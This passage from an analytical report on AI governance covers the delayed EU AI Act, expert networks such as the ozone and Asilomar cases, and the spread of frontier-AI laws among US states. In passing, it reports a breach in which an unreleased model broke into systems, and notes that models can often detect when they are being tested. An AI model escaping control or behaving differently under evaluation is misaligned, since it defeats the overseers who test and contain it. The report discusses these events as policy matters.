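The delay also has a longer effect than the table shows. A company that sells a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Hiring software that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years.

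### Learning, lobbying or unreadiness

The official explanation, given in the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the act were not ready on time. Standards matter because the act's requirements are broad. For instance, it asks for an appropriate level of accuracy, and a company has to work out what that means. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU has published a standard, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", so regulators start by assuming it complies with the act.

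The pattern of delays supports the EU's claim of unreadiness, although governments can easily use such a claim as an excuse. The EU postponed the duties that depended on missing standards and kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. If the largest AI companies had dictated the amendment, they would probably have sought relief from the rules written specifically for them.

Critics see lobbying behind the changes. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* (2026) summarises an Amnesty International analysis that calls the Commission's wider digital package an unprecedented rollback of protections and points to Amazon's lobbying budget of 7 million euros a year. Michael McNamara, who led the negotiations for Parliament, warned that moving AI rules into product laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society groups raised the same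 concern.

A lobbying budget shows only that a company tried to influence the law. *Omnibus agreement* (2026), by Linklaters, a law firm whose clients would mostly welcome lighter rules, judged the proposed simplifications modest and found that the negotiators had weakened them further. The machinery exemption is better evidence of pressure from industry, because late standards don't explain why the act should exempt machinery makers but still cover makers of lifts and toys. The Commission also justified the package on grounds of competitiveness, which suggests that political priorities had shifted since 2024, regardless of lobbying.

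There is less evidence of learning. The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody could have learned from their effects. Officials did learn that writing standards and setting up authorities takes longer than they had assumed, which is useful but did not improve their understanding of AI. The duty to make sure that staff understand the AI systems they use is a better example, because it had applied since February 2025. The amendment reduced it to a duty to support staff training, and the preamble cites companies' experience and data on the cost to small firms. But the companies that reported this experience were also paying for the training, and the preamble does not identify the data.

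Parliament and the Council added the new bans to the Commission's proposal in 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale around the turn of the year. As Kingdon would have expected, legislators attached a remedy for a recent scandal to a bill that was already advancing for other reasons.

Unreadiness thus best explains the delay, and industrial interests best explain the machinery exemption. Neither explains why the negotiators reached a deal as early as May. Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, had aimed for a text that month, and Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the pace to "intense pressure" to finish before the August deadline. The amendment took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, about a fifth of the time the original act took.

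### When the rules change and the problem doesn't

EU wildfire policy suggests that a government that keeps adjusting its rules may not be responding to the problem. In *The Power of Framing*, Ballereau and Saurugger (2026) traced the policy through 129 binding legal acts and more than 250 other documents. They found that the EU's policy instruments changed repeatedly from the 1980s while the underlying pattern of fires stayed largely the same, although they accept that fires became more intense.

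In 1992 the EU treated fires as a threat to farming and forestry, and paid for prevention. The European Parliament challenged later fire regulations in court because they were based on agricultural law, which gave Parliament little say. The court annulled them in 1999. Responsibility passed to environment officials, who linked fires to biodiversity and climate. From 2013 civil protection officials took the lead, and about 80 percent of a 368-million-euro budget went to emergency preparedness and response. By 2021 the share for the EU's civil protection programme was 95 percent. Each department added its own instruments and replaced few of the existing ones.

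Ballereau and Saurugger worked from official documents and did not interview the officials, so they may have missed what people privately learned from the fires. The deadly 2017 season did push policy further towards response, but the change of direction followed the change of department more closely than it followed the fires. This makes McNamara's worry about machinery more credible. Officials who specialise in machine safety will now write the AI requirements for machines, and they may define the problem as injury to workers and pay less attention to bias or surveillance.

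### What gradual change predicts for AI

If this account is right, agencies will act first, amendments will follow, and entirely new laws will come last. When a new kind of AI product causes concern in the EU, the first binding step should be a regulator's order under existing law or an amendment to the AI Act. If a new stand-alone EU law came first, that would be evidence against the account.

Deadlines, scheduled reviews and the progress of standards will probably determine when the law is amended. The Commission last proposed a delay eight and a half months before the duties were due. The same interval before the December 2027 deadline for stand-alone high-risk duties falls in mid-March 2027. If the main standards are still missing then, the Commission will probably propose another delay before December, even though the amendment set fixed dates to prevent this. The prediction is wrong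 if the duties apply on time without the standards, or if the EU postpones them again when the standards are ready.

One objection is that AI improves faster than governments can take small steps. The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued against Lindblom in 1964 that muddling through works only if existing policy is broadly satisfactory, and if the problem and the available remedies stay much the same from one step to the next. AI meets these conditions poorly. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimated that new capabilities in the leading models appear in openly available ones about six months later. Even the EU's hurried amendment took longer than that, and it mainly postponed duties.

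CEPS nevertheless thinks that no new law is needed, because the AI Act's provisions on systemic risk already mostly cover such capabilities. This is the gradualists' best answer, since a regulator with a broad enough law can act in days, as the Garante did. But the Hugging Face breach, a month after CEPS made this argument in June 2026, exposed a gap in those provisions. The act's definition of a serious incident did not clearly cover a break-in by an unreleased model.

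A large law written in advance would not necessarily have done better. The first draft of the AI Act, which was such a law, did not address general-purpose models. Small steps are a reasonable way to govern AI where the harm is familiar and reversible, as with privacy or misleading images. But Lindblom's defence of small steps depends on being able to correct a mistake at the next step, which may come too late for a harm that spreads within weeks and can't be undone.

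## Learning through networks of experts

When officials can't wait to see how a small step turns out, they often ask specialists to judge the danger. To explain when this advice changes policy, the American political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* that governments often don't know what is in their interest on technical questions, and that a well-organised network of experts can tell them.

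### How experts gain influence

Haas calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members can come from several professions and need not be scientists, but they share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and what a policy would do about it
- standards for deciding whether a claim is valid
- a policy project to which they apply their skills

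These criteria exclude most groups that try to influence governments. Economists share methods but no single policy project, so Haas calls them a profession, though the followers of Keynes might qualify as an epistemic community. An interest group has a project but keeps lobbying for it whatever the evidence shows. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about causes. In the dispute over whaling, the whale biologists were such a community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not.

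The process starts when officials face a problem they don't understand and can't tell which policy would serve them. It often takes a crisis to make them ask for help, although a scientific finding that reaches the news can have the same effect. The experts then explain the causes, which usually rules out some policies as unworkable. If members of the network also obtain posts in ministries and international bodies, their view can keep its influence after the alarm fades, though Haas's definition doesn't include such posts.

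When this happens, it is policy learning in the strict sense, though Haas defines knowledge as what people accept, whether or not it is correct. Officials can also consult experts without learning anything, to justify a decision they have already made, to postpone one, or to spread the blame if a decision goes badly.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research had looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. This weakens the evidence for the model, since researchers who choose a case because scientists were prominent in it will tend to find that scientists mattered. In the same way, a list of laws that followed disasters makes disasters look decisive.

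### The ozone layer

The best-known case is the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the thinly spread gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened it. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until radiation high in the atmosphere breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland proposed this before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

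| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| 1977 | The US Congress allows regulators to restrict CFCs without proof of harm, and a ban on most spray-can uses follows |
| March 1985 | The Vienna Convention commits governments to cooperate on research but sets no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a seasonal "ozone hole" over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont, the largest CFC maker, accepts international limits |
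| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC production by the end of the century |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports firm evidence that CFCs are destroying ozone |

Governments agreed to the cuts six months before the proof arrived. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* how weak the evidence looked at the time. He told the Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss outside Antarctica, and that computer models predicted no global loss for at least twenty more years at existing emission levels. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

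The scientists did have a shared body of data. Starting in 1984, about 150 of them from various countries produced a three-volume assessment of the atmosphere under American leadership. In Benedick's view, no political deal was possible without it. The protocol then made this kind of review permanent. Panels of experts reassess the science, the technology and the costs at regular intervals, and governments adjust the limits in response. Governments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90 and brought the deadlines forward. This is good evidence of learning, since they kept tightening the rules as their knowledge improved, long after 1987. The protocol also sets fixed times when new evidence must be considered, which most AI laws do not.

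Haas attributes a good deal of this to an epistemic community, and argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that its members influenced both the timing and the strictness of the rules. But *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list of the members Haas identified, includes Benedick and another senior State Department official alongside Molina, Rowland and scientists at NASA. If the community includes the people who negotiated the treaty, then it almost certainly influenced the treaty. It would be fairer to leave the diplomats out of the community and test whether the scientists persuaded them.

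### DuPont's interests and the word "hole"

Another explanation is that DuPont stood to gain from an international limit on CFCs. It had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, the spray-can ban had left American producers with too many factories and poor profits. Substitutes existed but would cost customers five to ten times as much, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. An international limit would create a market for substitutes, in which DuPont's research skills would give it an advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's change of position in 1986 the critical moment in the controversy. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, similarly emphasises companies' power over technology, since the ozone problem lent itself to a technical solution that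 only they could supply.

But profit alone doesn't explain the date. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded. It resumed the research after the ozone hole revived that threat. In June 1986 two of its scientists ran models like those in the international assessment and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone losses. The company's interest in substitutes made this conclusion easier to accept, but the conclusion came from the research that Haas credits.

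Karen Litfin, another American political scientist, raised a different objection in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a chapter in a book on climate science, explains that Litfin found many scientists reluctant to recommend policies, and that anyone could use their findings once they were published. The people with influence were "knowledge brokers", who translated the science for policymakers and chose how to present it. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), a review of Litfin's book, adds that she traced scientists' influence to their ability to persuade rather than the posts they held, which directly challenges Haas.

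The ozone hole supports Litfin's view. Grundmann points out in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that until 1985 people had worried about a gradual "thinning" of the layer. The word "hole" suggested a puncture instead. No model had predicted the hole, and scientists took more than two years to explain it, so for most of the negotiations it made the science less certain even as it made the politics much easier. American regulators argued that only an 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. This was a shrewd way to present the problem, because the build-up was much easier to calculate than the resulting loss of ozone.

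But some scientists were brokers themselves. James Lovelock, who at first opposed regulating CFCs, told Grundmann that Rowland had taken the argument to "every little town" and that politicians would probably never have treated the issue as serious otherwise. Experts and brokers are therefore less distinct than Litfin's account suggests.

The role of consensus is also disputed. Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* rejects the common story that scientific agreement drove ozone policy. Christie's *The scientific consensus* quotes a judgement that in 1978 scientists agreed only that CFCs were a potentially serious but unconfirmed danger. The United States nevertheless restricted spray cans at about that time. If Haas is right about ozone, scientists only needed to agree that the danger was credible, a much lower standard than agreeing that it was real.

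Climate change shows how much governments' response to expert advice depends on cost. By 1985 climate scientists had an international network, and that year 89 participants from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria and confirmed the warming trend. Three years later a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in rich countries' emissions by 2005. Governments responded by creating the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but emissions kept rising. Haas blames the panel's design, which lets governments elect its chair and keep the scientists on a "tight leash". Haas also gives a simpler reason, which is that the cuts were expensive and the costs fell unequally. No company was waiting to sell a substitute for oil, as DuPont was for CFCs.

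### Asilomar and autonomous weapons

Biologists once went further than the ozone scientists and restricted their own work. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes that made it dangerous. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and they largely did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They also agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments.

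The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. The research had not harmed anyone. The case fits Haas's criteria well. The scientists shared methods and a policy project, and the NIH had already set up an advisory committee on which some of them could serve.

It was also an easy case, because the scientists who feared the experiments were the ones doing them. They could stop without anyone's permission, and they had little money at stake. They also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and some of them hoped to head off legislation. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding. They were quick to write and easy to correct, as Collingridge would have wanted. By the early 1980s the NIH had relaxed most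 of them, as experience suggested that the scientists had overestimated the danger.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have moved slowly. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss them under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. In 2015, thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on such weapons beyond meaningful human control. Governments did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Negotiators have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

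The researchers who signed the letter could not stop an army from buying weapons. The talks also run by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, and both the United States and Russia resisted binding rules. Above all, these governments lacked the uncertainty that Haas's model requires. They knew the weapons might be useful to them, and a better explanation of how the weapons worked was unlikely to change that. Haas cites a similar limit from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts' agreement mattered only in areas away from the main political fights.

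### Do AI experts form such a community?

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the ozone assessment. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full edition, from January 2025, as the work of 96 independent experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

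These experts and their colleagues only partly meet Haas's criteria. They share values only loosely. Nearly all want AI to benefit people and not harm them, but some worry most about discrimination and surveillance today, and others about the risk of a catastrophe.

Their beliefs about causes partly overlap. The international report found established evidence that AI contributes to scams, sexual images made without consent, biased decisions, false information and privacy breaches. It called the evidence unclear but growing for large job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of human control. Some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. They also disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The Hugging Face breach has since made loss of control harder to dismiss, but it did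 not settle how much worse such an event could be.

The greatest weakness is the lack of agreed standards of proof. When atmospheric scientists disagreed about chlorine, they could send up an aircraft to measure it. Bommasani and colleagues call the methods for testing AI models immature and ad hoc, and note that models can often detect when they are being tested. Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues accept simulations and historical comparisons, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed a draft of their report, objects to policy based on untestable risk estimates.

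AI experts come closest to being a community in the policies they support. They broadly agree on how governments should find out more, but much less on what to forbid. Even the two sides in the dispute over waiting for evidence favour disclosure, incident reports and outside testing. The international report recommends no policies, so its writers did not have to agree on any.

AI experts have posts inside government. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other countries followed. The institutes hired technical staff and tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2025, politicians in both countries kept the experts in government but changed what their posts were for. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards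 and Innovation.

### Experts who work for the companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that regulation would bind. No good count of them exists, partly because there is no agreed definition of an expert. The best available evidence is where new researchers take jobs. Stanford's AI Index reports that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011, although most of them do not work on safety or policy.

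The California report lists a university or think tank affiliation for each of its 23 authors, which understates their connections with industry. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, also runs World Labs, an AI start-up. The earlier appeal for evidence-based policy that Bommasani led had already drawn a complaint about undisclosed ties.

Experts with ties to industry can still be right, and DuPont's scientists reached much the same conclusion about ozone as the academics. But such ties make Haas's test hard to apply. Haas expects experts to change their position when the evidence goes against it, and a researcher whose savings are in an AI company's shares has a financial reason not to. Company researchers also see unreleased models that nobody else can examine, so governments still need them. The resignation that stirred the US Senate in September 2026 was influential because the person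 who resigned had worked at Anthropic.

### The California report and state law

California tried something close to Haas's model. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing generative AI. Their team published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June. The team noted that between the draft and the final report, evidence had grown that models could help novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It took no position on any bill. The report's eight principles centre on "trust but verify", which means relying on the companies' expertise while requiring disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm.

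Within a month, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, added disclosure and incident-reporting duties to a narrower bill, which became SB 53. Expert influence is rarely more direct, but the report did more to help legislators choose among existing ideas than to give them new ones. SB 1047 had already contained whistleblower protections, incident reports and outside audits. The ideas that fitted the report's emphasis on transparency mostly survived, while the shutdown capability that SB 1047 required did not return. Mandatory audits were also left out, even though the report favoured outside evaluation, so the legislature did not simply adopt the experts' proposals.

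Newsom also chose the experts. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 before he vetoed it, so he could expect advice compatible with the veto. Asking for their report postponed a decision, and the report later made a new law easier to sign. Haas would recognise both as political uses of expertise. It is hard to tell whether Newsom learned anything from the report or gained support for a view he already held.

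Not all experts get involved this early. *Regulating AI* (2026), which analyses 18 reports by state committees on AI, notes the criticism that researchers who study how people use computers have often engaged with policy only after harm was evident.

### Do legislators prefer facts or stories?

Haas's model assumes that officials want information when a subject is technical. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly as many as there are state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their measures after seeing the results.

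One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Another described competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar. In their own summary, republished by The Living Library, they report that stories raised engagement by about 30 percent compared with the plain description. Expert information did no better than the stories.

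That increase is relative, so if 100 offices in every thousand had responded to the plain description, about 130 would have responded to a story. A click also shows only that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious. The experiment can't show whether facts matter more later, when legislators have to define an incident or choose a threshold. But it counts against the idea that experts have a special advantage in getting a technical subject onto the agenda. Rowland's lecture tours and the picture of the ozone hole suggest that experts do better when they can also tell a story.

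### What expert networks predict for AI

If stories interest legislators as much as facts do, experts would probably have more influence over the content of AI rules than over when governments adopt them. The older cases support only part of this prediction.

The ozone case supports the claim about content, though imperfectly. The choice of chemicals and the later revisions followed the science closely, but no model singled out the 50 percent cut, which lay between the freeze that DuPont's assessment supported and the 85 percent cut that American regulators said was necessary. The case partly contradicts the claim about timing. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the pressure for new rules faded. The Reagan administration was hostile to regulation anyway, but the lower forecast made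 delay much easier to defend.

Asilomar contradicts the claim more plainly, because the scientists decided both when to stop and what the rules should say. The first American law on recombinant DNA fits better, because a local political fight determined its date and experts had already written most of its rules. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to a planned laboratory at Harvard, and the city halted some experiments. That law, an ordinance the city passed in 1977, mostly applied the NIH guidelines, with some additions.

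In both cases, only scientists could detect the danger, whether chlorine in the upper atmosphere or a new gene in a bacterium, so there was no alarm until they raised one. Most of AI's harms are easier to see, because people use the products every day and journalists report the failures. Experts will therefore probably have little control over when rules on chatbots or hiring software are made. They will probably have more control when the danger is inside a laboratory, as with unreleased models or AI that improves itself, and the most when researchers could refuse to continue the work.

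An expert report on publicly visible AI harms is unlikely to lead to a major national statute within eighteen months unless a disaster, a popular product, a deadline or a bill already under negotiation also contributes. It would count against this prediction if legislators began drafting such a statute after the report and passed it within that time without any of these factors.

When the US Congress passes a major AI law, most of the main duties it imposes should already appear in expert reports published at least a year earlier. That alone is a weak test, because such reports recommend so many things that almost any law will match some of them. The evidence would be stronger if the law also borrowed something distinctive, such as a report's definition of an incident or its method for deciding which models to cover. If legislators instead write those parts themselves or take them from company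 proposals, experts have less influence over content than the model implies.

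## How rules spread from one government to another

Officials who want to regulate a new technology can ask experts what to do or read another government's law. Policy diffusion of this kind can spread a good rule quickly, but it can also spread an untested one, so it matters why one government copies another.

### Four reasons to copy

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguished four reasons a city adopts a rule that another government already has, and tested them on antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. Only one of the four is policy learning, in which officials look at how a rule worked elsewhere and adopt it because it succeeded. The second is competition, in which officials worry about losing business, for instance if smokers would drive to restaurants in the next town. The third is imitation, in which a city copies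 a leading city to resemble it, whatever the rule's effects. The fourth is coercion, in which a state passes its own law or forbids local ones, which American lawyers call preemption.

The mechanisms are hard to tell apart because learning, competition and imitation all make a city more likely to act after its neighbours do. Shipan and Volden therefore needed a different measure for each mechanism and a method that could analyse them together.

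That method is event-history analysis. Like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, it counts each government while it has not yet acted, but it also estimates what raises or lowers the chance of acting in a given year. Shipan and Volden's data have one row for each city, year and type of rule: smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. Each row is marked 0 if the city has not yet passed the rule and 1 if it passes the rule that year. After that, the city has no more rows for that rule.

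Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of adopting a rule in any year, plus 10 percentage points for every neighbour that already has it.

| Year | Neighbours with the rule | Chance of adopting this year | Chance of still having no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% | 77% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 58% |
| 5 | 3 | 35% | 37% |

The last column multiplies the yearly chances of not acting: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.37. The state therefore has a 63 percent chance of adopting the rule within five years, compared with 23 percent if no neighbour had adopted it. Researchers work in the other direction, estimating the yearly chances from records of when states acted. If states with no adopting neighbour acted in 10 of 200 state-years, and states with two acted in 25 of 100, the yearly chances are 5 and 25 percent, a difference of 10 points per neighbour.

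Adding percentage points to a probability would eventually take it above 100 percent, so Shipan and Volden estimated changes in the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The last column below expresses the estimates from their combined model as changes in the odds.

| Mechanism | Measure | Change in odds, tested alone | Change in odds, all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in cities with the rule | +49% per 10 points | +38% |
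| Competition | People in nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own population | −33% for a typical (one standard deviation) increase | Estimate about a quarter smaller |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city has the rule | Three times as high | +58% |
| Coercion | A state law on the same subject | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | State preemption of local rules | −94% | −94% |

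Much of what looked like imitation was therefore something else, mostly learning from cities in general. When Shipan and Volden used neighbouring cities' choices from two years earlier, the estimate for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This supports the distinction between imitation and learning, because a city that wants to look like its bigger neighbour does so soon or not at all, while evidence about a rule stays useful for longer.

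The learning result is still the least secure. Shipan and Volden measured officials' opportunity to learn by how many people already lived under the rule. They did not measure whether officials had studied its results. They argue that this approach is reasonable for smoking, where the rules worked and cities rarely repealed them. But cities in one state may also come to dislike smoke at the same time, and the data would look much the same even if none had learned from the others.

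The preemption result is much stronger. A city with a 10 percent yearly chance of acting would have about a 0.7 percent chance after preemption. But a warning that preemption is coming can have the opposite effect. When North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass rules that would survive its preemption law, they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

### Whether governments copy what works

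Officials' interest in other governments' policies depends partly on ideology and party. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures to local officials across the United States and asked whether they wanted to know more. Officials whose ideology predisposed them against a policy were less interested. Their interest rose if the description emphasised that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Even officials who would normally favour the policy were less willing to learn from the other party.

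This was an experiment, so it avoids a problem with studies of real laws, in which two Republican cities may pass the same rule just because their voters are similar. But asking for more information is a much smaller step than passing a law.

Governments also learn from each other what wins elections. Gilardi (2010) studied cuts to unemployment benefits and found that right-wing governments were more likely than left-wing ones to copy other countries' cuts when experience suggested that a government could cut benefits and still be re-elected. Left-wing governments were less likely than right-wing ones to copy the cuts when they seemed to go with higher unemployment. Two governments can therefore draw different lessons from the same foreign reform, including one that is only about electoral tactics.

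### California, New York and Illinois

American rules for developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, started with California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later, after an expert report, he signed the narrower SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, describes the act's final requirements.

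| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Main size test | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer has over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer has over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
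| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect in January 2027. It is similar to the other two laws, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

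New York adopted California's revenue threshold and its central duty to publish a framework for managing severe risks. New York added a shorter deadline and Illinois added audits, but SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, had contained both. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills with annual audits, three months before any frontier law was signed in California. Provisions can spread from a vetoed bill, but a standard event-history analysis would miss this because it would record California in 2024 as a 0, meaning that it adopted no law.

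Neither state can have learned whether California's law worked, because New York's governor signed before SB 53 took effect and Illinois's legislature passed its bill only about five months after. They could have learned that a governor would sign such a law and that the industry would tolerate it, which is closer to what Gilardi's right-wing governments learned. They may also have imitated California, or wanted to spare companies a third set of definitions. Fear of losing business probably mattered less than it did for restaurants, because a developer that moves its office to Texas is still subject to New York's law if it offers its models in New York.

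When governments copy a law to keep rules uniform, they can also copy its faults. New York's governor brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law before signing it. California, however, has been reconsidering its definition of an incident since the Hugging Face breach.

### How AI became a partisan subject

All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, but early state AI laws had broader political support. State legislatures considered around 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, and some had strong support from both parties. To find out why, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They also studied four legislative debates over AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

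Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new subject partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy field it falls into. AI had no settled field of its own, so sponsors could choose one, which they call "subsystem shopping". A bill about software that helps set bail could be presented as a matter of racial justice, which divides the parties, or of open government, which divides them less. Academics, whom both parties trusted, spoke for some of the bills, and many of the proposals were mild, which also helped limit partisanship.

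Agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions, companies coordinated their lobbying more, and legislators moved from mild measures to strict ones. This part of the argument is less certain because the survey and the case studies end in 2022. Only about 2 percent of the legislators emailed took part in the survey, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The case studies also cover only bills that passed, which tend to be the ones that avoided a partisan fight.

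Utah will be an early test of how far rules for frontier AI can spread across party lines. In 2026, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House had opposed it. Fiefia will bring the bill back next session, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's legislators are also considering mandatory audits. If Butler and colleagues' result carries over from city officials to state legislators, a Utah law would interest other Republican legislatures more than another California law would.

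### The Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect* (2020), by Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School, argues that many of the rules that spread between countries come from the European Union. Companies want to sell in the EU, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one, they make the version that meets European rules and sell it everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. Companies that have paid to comply then have a reason to want the same rules for their rivals at home, which can lead other governments to pass similar laws. She calls this the de jure Brussels effect.

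Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. It must also regulate something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, and companies must find it impractical to treat Europe separately. Privacy law is the standard example of success. Many countries wrote laws resembling the GDPR, and some large companies extended parts of it to customers outside Europe.

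AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole world, so a European duty to test it for severe risks or document its training also affects the model Americans use. Companies can meet other duties, such as labeling a chatbot's output or supervising hiring software, in Europe alone. They have already treated Europe separately by releasing dozens of models there late or not at all, and OpenAI once blocked ChatGPT only in Italy. Separating customers by nationality is harder, as Anthropic found when American export controls made it suspend two models for everyone.

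Even where companies apply one safety framework worldwide, the EU may not be the reason. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, sixteen AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. The EU and California later required what the leading developers had already agreed to do.

The evidence that governments have copied the act is mixed. South Korea is the strongest example of the Brussels effect. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk systems. But the largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with European-style risk categories in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties for companies. Canada's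 AI bill, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems, died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended at the prime minister's request.

Within the United States, Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 act put duties on developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

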